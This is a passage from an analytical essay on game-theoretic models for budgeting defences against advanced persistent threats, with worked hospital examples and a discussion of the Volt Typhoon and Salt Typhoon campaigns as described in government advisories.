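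In Yang and colleagues' model, a machine is compromised sooner if the attacker spends more on it or already controls its neighbours. They proved that extra connections between machines and longer campaigns both raise the organisation's risk. They couldn't prove which attack plan does the most damage, but they conjecture that a step-by-step search finds it. In their experiments, the plan from that search did more damage than five simpler plans.

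In *Defending against the advanced persistent threat*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) look for the best defence against such a campaign. Their defender minimises the same kind of total plus the cost of prevention and recovery. At each moment, the best recovery plan cleans a machine at the maximum rate if spending one more unit on cleaning would save more than one unit of future loss, and at the minimum rate otherwise.

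Their attacker, however, fixes the effort on each machine in advance and never changes it. This poorly describes an adaptive intruder, who could turn to the machines that the plan neglects. Both groups also set a machine's value equal to its number of connections, so a well-protected archive with a single connection would have almost no value.

### Models with one prize

Time in the system is the wrong measure if the attacker wants to destroy something. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) points out that an attacker may wreck the critical asset very quickly, so a defender who minimises the length of the intrusion may not minimise the damage. Its example is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant.

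The game Cut-The-Rope models this kind of APT. An intruder moves unseen through a network towards one critical asset, and the defender occasionally checks a machine. If the intruder has left a backdoor there, the defender removes it and the intruder falls back to the previous machine on the path. In the original game, the intruder commits to a whole path at the start. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) instead has the intruder study the defences first and choose the next step at each machine. This fits NIST's description better.

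*Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2022) also gives the attacker a single target. Its example is a network of three machines with eight routes to the target. The defender can't tell where the intruder is, or whether there is one, and so plans for the worst case. Unusually, the model represents the outcome of each pair of moves as a distribution of losses instead of an average, because experts often disagree about how well a defence works.

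To choose between distributions, Rass and colleagues compare the chances of the most severe loss and look at the next level only if those are equal. In their example, the severity depends on how close the intruder gets to the target. Here is an invented choice between two plans:

| | Severe loss | Medium loss | Low loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| Plan B | 6% | 4% | 90% |

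The method of Rass and colleagues selects plan A. If the three losses were 100, 20 and 1, the expected loss would be about 17 under plan A and 8 under plan B, so a planner minimising expected loss would select plan B. Rass and colleagues reply that risk management is mainly about extreme events, since systems can absorb small disturbances. That is reasonable for a nuclear plant, but the method shares the main drawback of the strict most-valuable-asset rule. The guarantee is also limited, because an attacker who can't raise the chance of a severe loss may still be able to raise the chance of a medium one.

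These models differ because the groups make different assumptions about what the attacker wants. Yang and colleagues and Li and colleagues assume the attacker wants to steal, so their models add up losses. Rass and colleagues assume the attacker wants to reach a particular machine, so they model a game over the routes to it. All three groups illustrate their models with computed examples, which can't show which assumption is right.

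Huang and Zhu warn against spending everything on defending the prize itself, even when the attacker has only one target. They modelled an intrusion in stages, from a phishing email to the sensors of a simulated chemical plant. Defence at the final stage usually came too late against a well-prepared attacker, so they recommend acting while the intruder is still in the office network.

### Attack graphs

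An attack graph is a map of the steps an intruder can take, with a probability of success for each step. Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, use one to combine both views. The chance that an attacker reaches an asset is the chance of success along the most vulnerable path to it, and the defender's cost is the sum over all assets:

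$$\sum_m A_m \, \max_{P} \prod_{(i,j) \in P} p_{ij}(x_{ij})$$

Here $A_m$ is the loss if an attacker reaches asset $m$, $P$ is a path to that asset, and $p_{ij}$ is the chance that the attacker gets from point $i$ to point $j$ when the defender spends $x_{ij}$ on that step. One formula for the effect of spending is $p_{ij} = p^0_{ij}\,e^{-x_{ij}}$, where $p^0_{ij}$ is the chance with no spending.

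Suppose a hospital has patient records worth 100 and a payroll system worth 40. An intruder can start from a staff laptop, with a 0.5 chance of success, or from a remote-access portal, with a 0.2 chance. From either starting point, the intruder can reach either asset.

| Asset | Path through a laptop | Path through the portal | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records (100) | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 20 |
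| Payroll (40) | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 16 |

Only the larger probability in each row counts, so the total is 36. The hospital has 1 unit to spend. It could protect the laptops, because both assets are easiest to reach from there. It could guard the records by strengthening the defenses at the last step on each path to them. Or it could divide the money between the two entry points.

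| Plan | Records | Payroll | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything on the laptops | 18.0 | 5.9 | 23.9 |
| Last steps to the records | 11.5 | 16.0 | 27.5 |
| 0.55 on laptops, 0.45 on the portal | 11.5 | 9.2 | 20.7 |

If the hospital secures only the laptops, an intruder who wants the records will come through the portal. Dividing the money between the entry points protects the records exactly as well as guarding them directly, and it also protects payroll at no extra cost. This depends on the layout. If there were fifty entry points and one last step to the records, the money would be better spent on that step.

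The divided plan has both the smallest total and the smallest worst loss. If the hospital has a second system just like payroll, the two objectives lead to different plans. Moving money from the portal to the laptops then gives the smallest total, cutting it from 29.9 to 29.1, but raises the expected loss of the records from 11.5 to 14.6. That change is worthwhile only if intruders go after all three systems.

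The sum in this model represents a separate attacker for each asset, or one attacker who comes back for each. Abdallah and colleagues assume that defenders detect and remove an attacker whose attempt fails at any point. A persistent attacker may survive a failure and try the other path. If the two attempts are independent, the chance of reaching the unprotected records is 34% instead of 20%, so considering only the most vulnerable path understates the risk from an APT.

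### Reaching one employee through another

Investigators of APT attacks usually find that the intruder first got in several steps away from the final target. *Many Phish in the C* (Embrey and Kaivanto, 2018) calls this pattern stepping-stone penetration and explains it by how people read email. Sometimes people think about a message, but sometimes they click on impulse because it frightens or tempts them, or out of routine because it looks like ordinary work from a colleague.

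An outsider can easily provoke an impulsive click but can't imitate routine work well without knowing how the organisation operates. The attacker therefore starts by sending many people a message designed to make them click on impulse. Anyone who does gives the attacker inside information, such as colleagues' names and current projects, which the attacker uses to write a convincing routine message to the intended target.

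This detour can be more likely to succeed than a direct attack. Suppose a hospital has 10 ICT staff and 400 other employees, and 1% of people click on the impulsive message. The chance of at least one click is about 10% among the ICT staff and 98% among the others. If a routine message from a hacked colleague then deceives each ICT employee with a probability of 20%, the chance of deceiving at least one is 89%. The detour therefore succeeds about 88% of the time, compared with 10% for the direct attack.

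Embrey and Kaivanto rate the effort and success of each kind of message only as low, medium or high, so their model explains the pattern without measuring it. Their account still shows a gap in any budget that values each group by its own assets. In the hospital with three user groups, the figures 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 can again stand for the chances that an attack on ICT, clinical and administrative staff, respectively, succeeds. Suppose that an intruder who has deceived a member of the clinical or administrative staff has a 50% chance of getting from there to the ICT assets.

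The most vulnerable path to the ICT assets now runs through the administrative staff, with a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the direct path. The expected loss of the ICT assets doubles from 20 to 40, and the total for the three groups rises from 65 to 85. Adding the onward loss to every group that leads to ICT would count the same loss of 100 several times. The attack-graph formula avoids this by counting each asset once.

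### Two campaigns

Official advisories offer some evidence about what real APTs want. The fullest account of Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese state, is a February 2024 advisory on the group's long-term presence in American infrastructure networks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and partners in four other countries. Volt Typhoon broke into the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and kept access to some of them for at least five years.

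The intruders took little apart from login data. They repeatedly stole the file that holds the scrambled passwords of every account on a network, in one case probably from three servers over four years, and otherwise did little on the networks. In one confirmed case they reached a control system, which runs physical equipment, and could have moved to a second. CISA and its US partners conclude with high confidence that the group wants to be able to disrupt such equipment, and CISA (2024) repeated in a March fact sheet that the group would do so in a major crisis or conflict.

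Volt Typhoon fits neither side of the dispute well. It entered many organisations, as an attacker seeking the most total damage would, but it avoided causing damage. A water company's recorded losses from the group might be almost nothing. The loss that matters would come all at once, and it depends on whether the intruders are still inside when a crisis starts.

If intruders get into a water company an average of ten years after it removed the last ones, and stay for five, they are inside a third of the time. Doubling the average gap to twenty years would cut that to 20%, and so would halving the length of their stay. Finding and removing them within six months would bring it below 5%. A company facing this kind of campaign should start with the control systems whose failure would do the most harm, then compare prevention and detection by how much each reduces the share of time intruders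 are inside.

The inference about the group's purpose could be wrong, because nobody has seen the attack it is supposedly preparing. But theft of secrets would be a poor explanation for years of quiet access to water and energy companies.

Salt Typhoon better fits the claim that APTs go after many targets. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from twelve other countries also signed, describes activity since at least 2021 that partly overlaps with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. The attackers broke into telecommunications, government, transport, hotel and military networks, and often changed router settings so they could return. The agencies say the stolen data can help Chinese intelligence services identify people and track their communications and movements around the world.

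Each extra network adds to that picture, so a telephone company or a government facing this campaign has good reason to add up losses across systems and over time. But the attackers want information, and the damage is a by-product. Nothing in the advisory suggests that they choose targets to maximise the victims' losses, which is what Panda and colleagues assume.

The attackers' methods also make it harder to distinguish APTs from mass attackers. The agencies had seen no use of previously unknown flaws. The attackers used publicly known flaws to exploit large numbers of exposed devices at once, and returned to some of those devices later. Prompt patching, a standard defence against commodity attacks, would therefore have helped against this campaign too.

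The attackers also broke into devices whose owners didn't interest them, to use as routes to their intended targets. Volt Typhoon similarly relayed its traffic through outdated routers in homes and small offices. The owner of such a router may lose almost nothing. If a new router costs $500 and would save its owner $100 and other people $5,000, the owner will keep the old one under any objective that counts only the owner's losses.

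Two campaigns are a small and probably skewed sample. Agencies can describe only the intrusions that somebody has found, and a group that breaks into hundreds of networks is easier to find than one that breaks into one company to steal a single file.

### Fitting the objective to the campaign

The attack-graph formula can represent each kind of campaign if the sum covers only the set $W$ of assets that the intruder wants:

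$$\sum_{m \in W} A_m \, \max_{P} \prod_{(i,j) \in P} p_{ij}(x_{ij})$$

For a collector of data such as Salt Typhoon, $W$ contains nearly everything, which gives a summed loss. For a saboteur with one aim, as with Stuxnet, $W$ contains a single asset, and the defender should block the easiest routes to it. For Volt Typhoon, $W$ is the set of control systems that would matter in a crisis. The worst-target objective over assets fits an intruder who will take one thing and has no fixed preference, so the defender must prepare for any choice. It doesn't fit an intruder with a fixed target, because protecting other assets doesn't change what that intruder wants.

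The common view is partly right, because the easiest route matters in every case. The hospital's three plans from the earlier budget comparison show how much it matters. The table gives their expected losses when the groups are separate and when an intruder can move from the other two groups to the ICT assets, again with a 50% chance. The last row is the plan with the smallest total once intruders can move.

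| Plan (spending on ICT, clinical, administration) | Wants everything, groups separate | Wants ICT assets, groups separate | Wants everything, can move | Wants ICT assets, can move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summed loss (0.75, 1.03, 0.22) | 31.3 | 4.5 | 62.6 | 35.8 |
| Worst target (0.25, 0.73, 1.02) | 36.1 | 12.0 | 48.2 | 24.1 |
| Most valuable asset (2, 0, 0) | 45.4 | 0.4 | 85.0 | 40.0 |
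| Summed loss with routes (0, 0.61, 1.39) | 43.5 | 20.0 | 43.5 | 20.0 |

When intruders can move between groups, the original summed-loss plan and the ICT-only plan do badly because they give the administrative staff little or no protection. The worst-target plan does better, but only because it happens to spend half the budget on that group. The plan with the smallest total loss gives the ICT staff nothing. Even a hospital that cared only about its ICT assets should put 1.61 units into administration, 0.33 into the clinical group and 0.06 into ICT, which would leave an expected loss of 17.9.

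These figures assume that training doesn't help ICT staff resist a message from a hacked colleague. If training worked as well against those messages as against outside email, the ICT-only plan would leave an expected loss of 0.7 at the ICT assets and would again be the best way to protect them. Embrey and Kaivanto doubt that ordinary training works that well, because courses teach people to judge suspicious messages and a good imitation of routine work doesn't seem suspicious. They recommend unannounced tests with several kinds of message, which would let a hospital measure the difference before dividing its budget.
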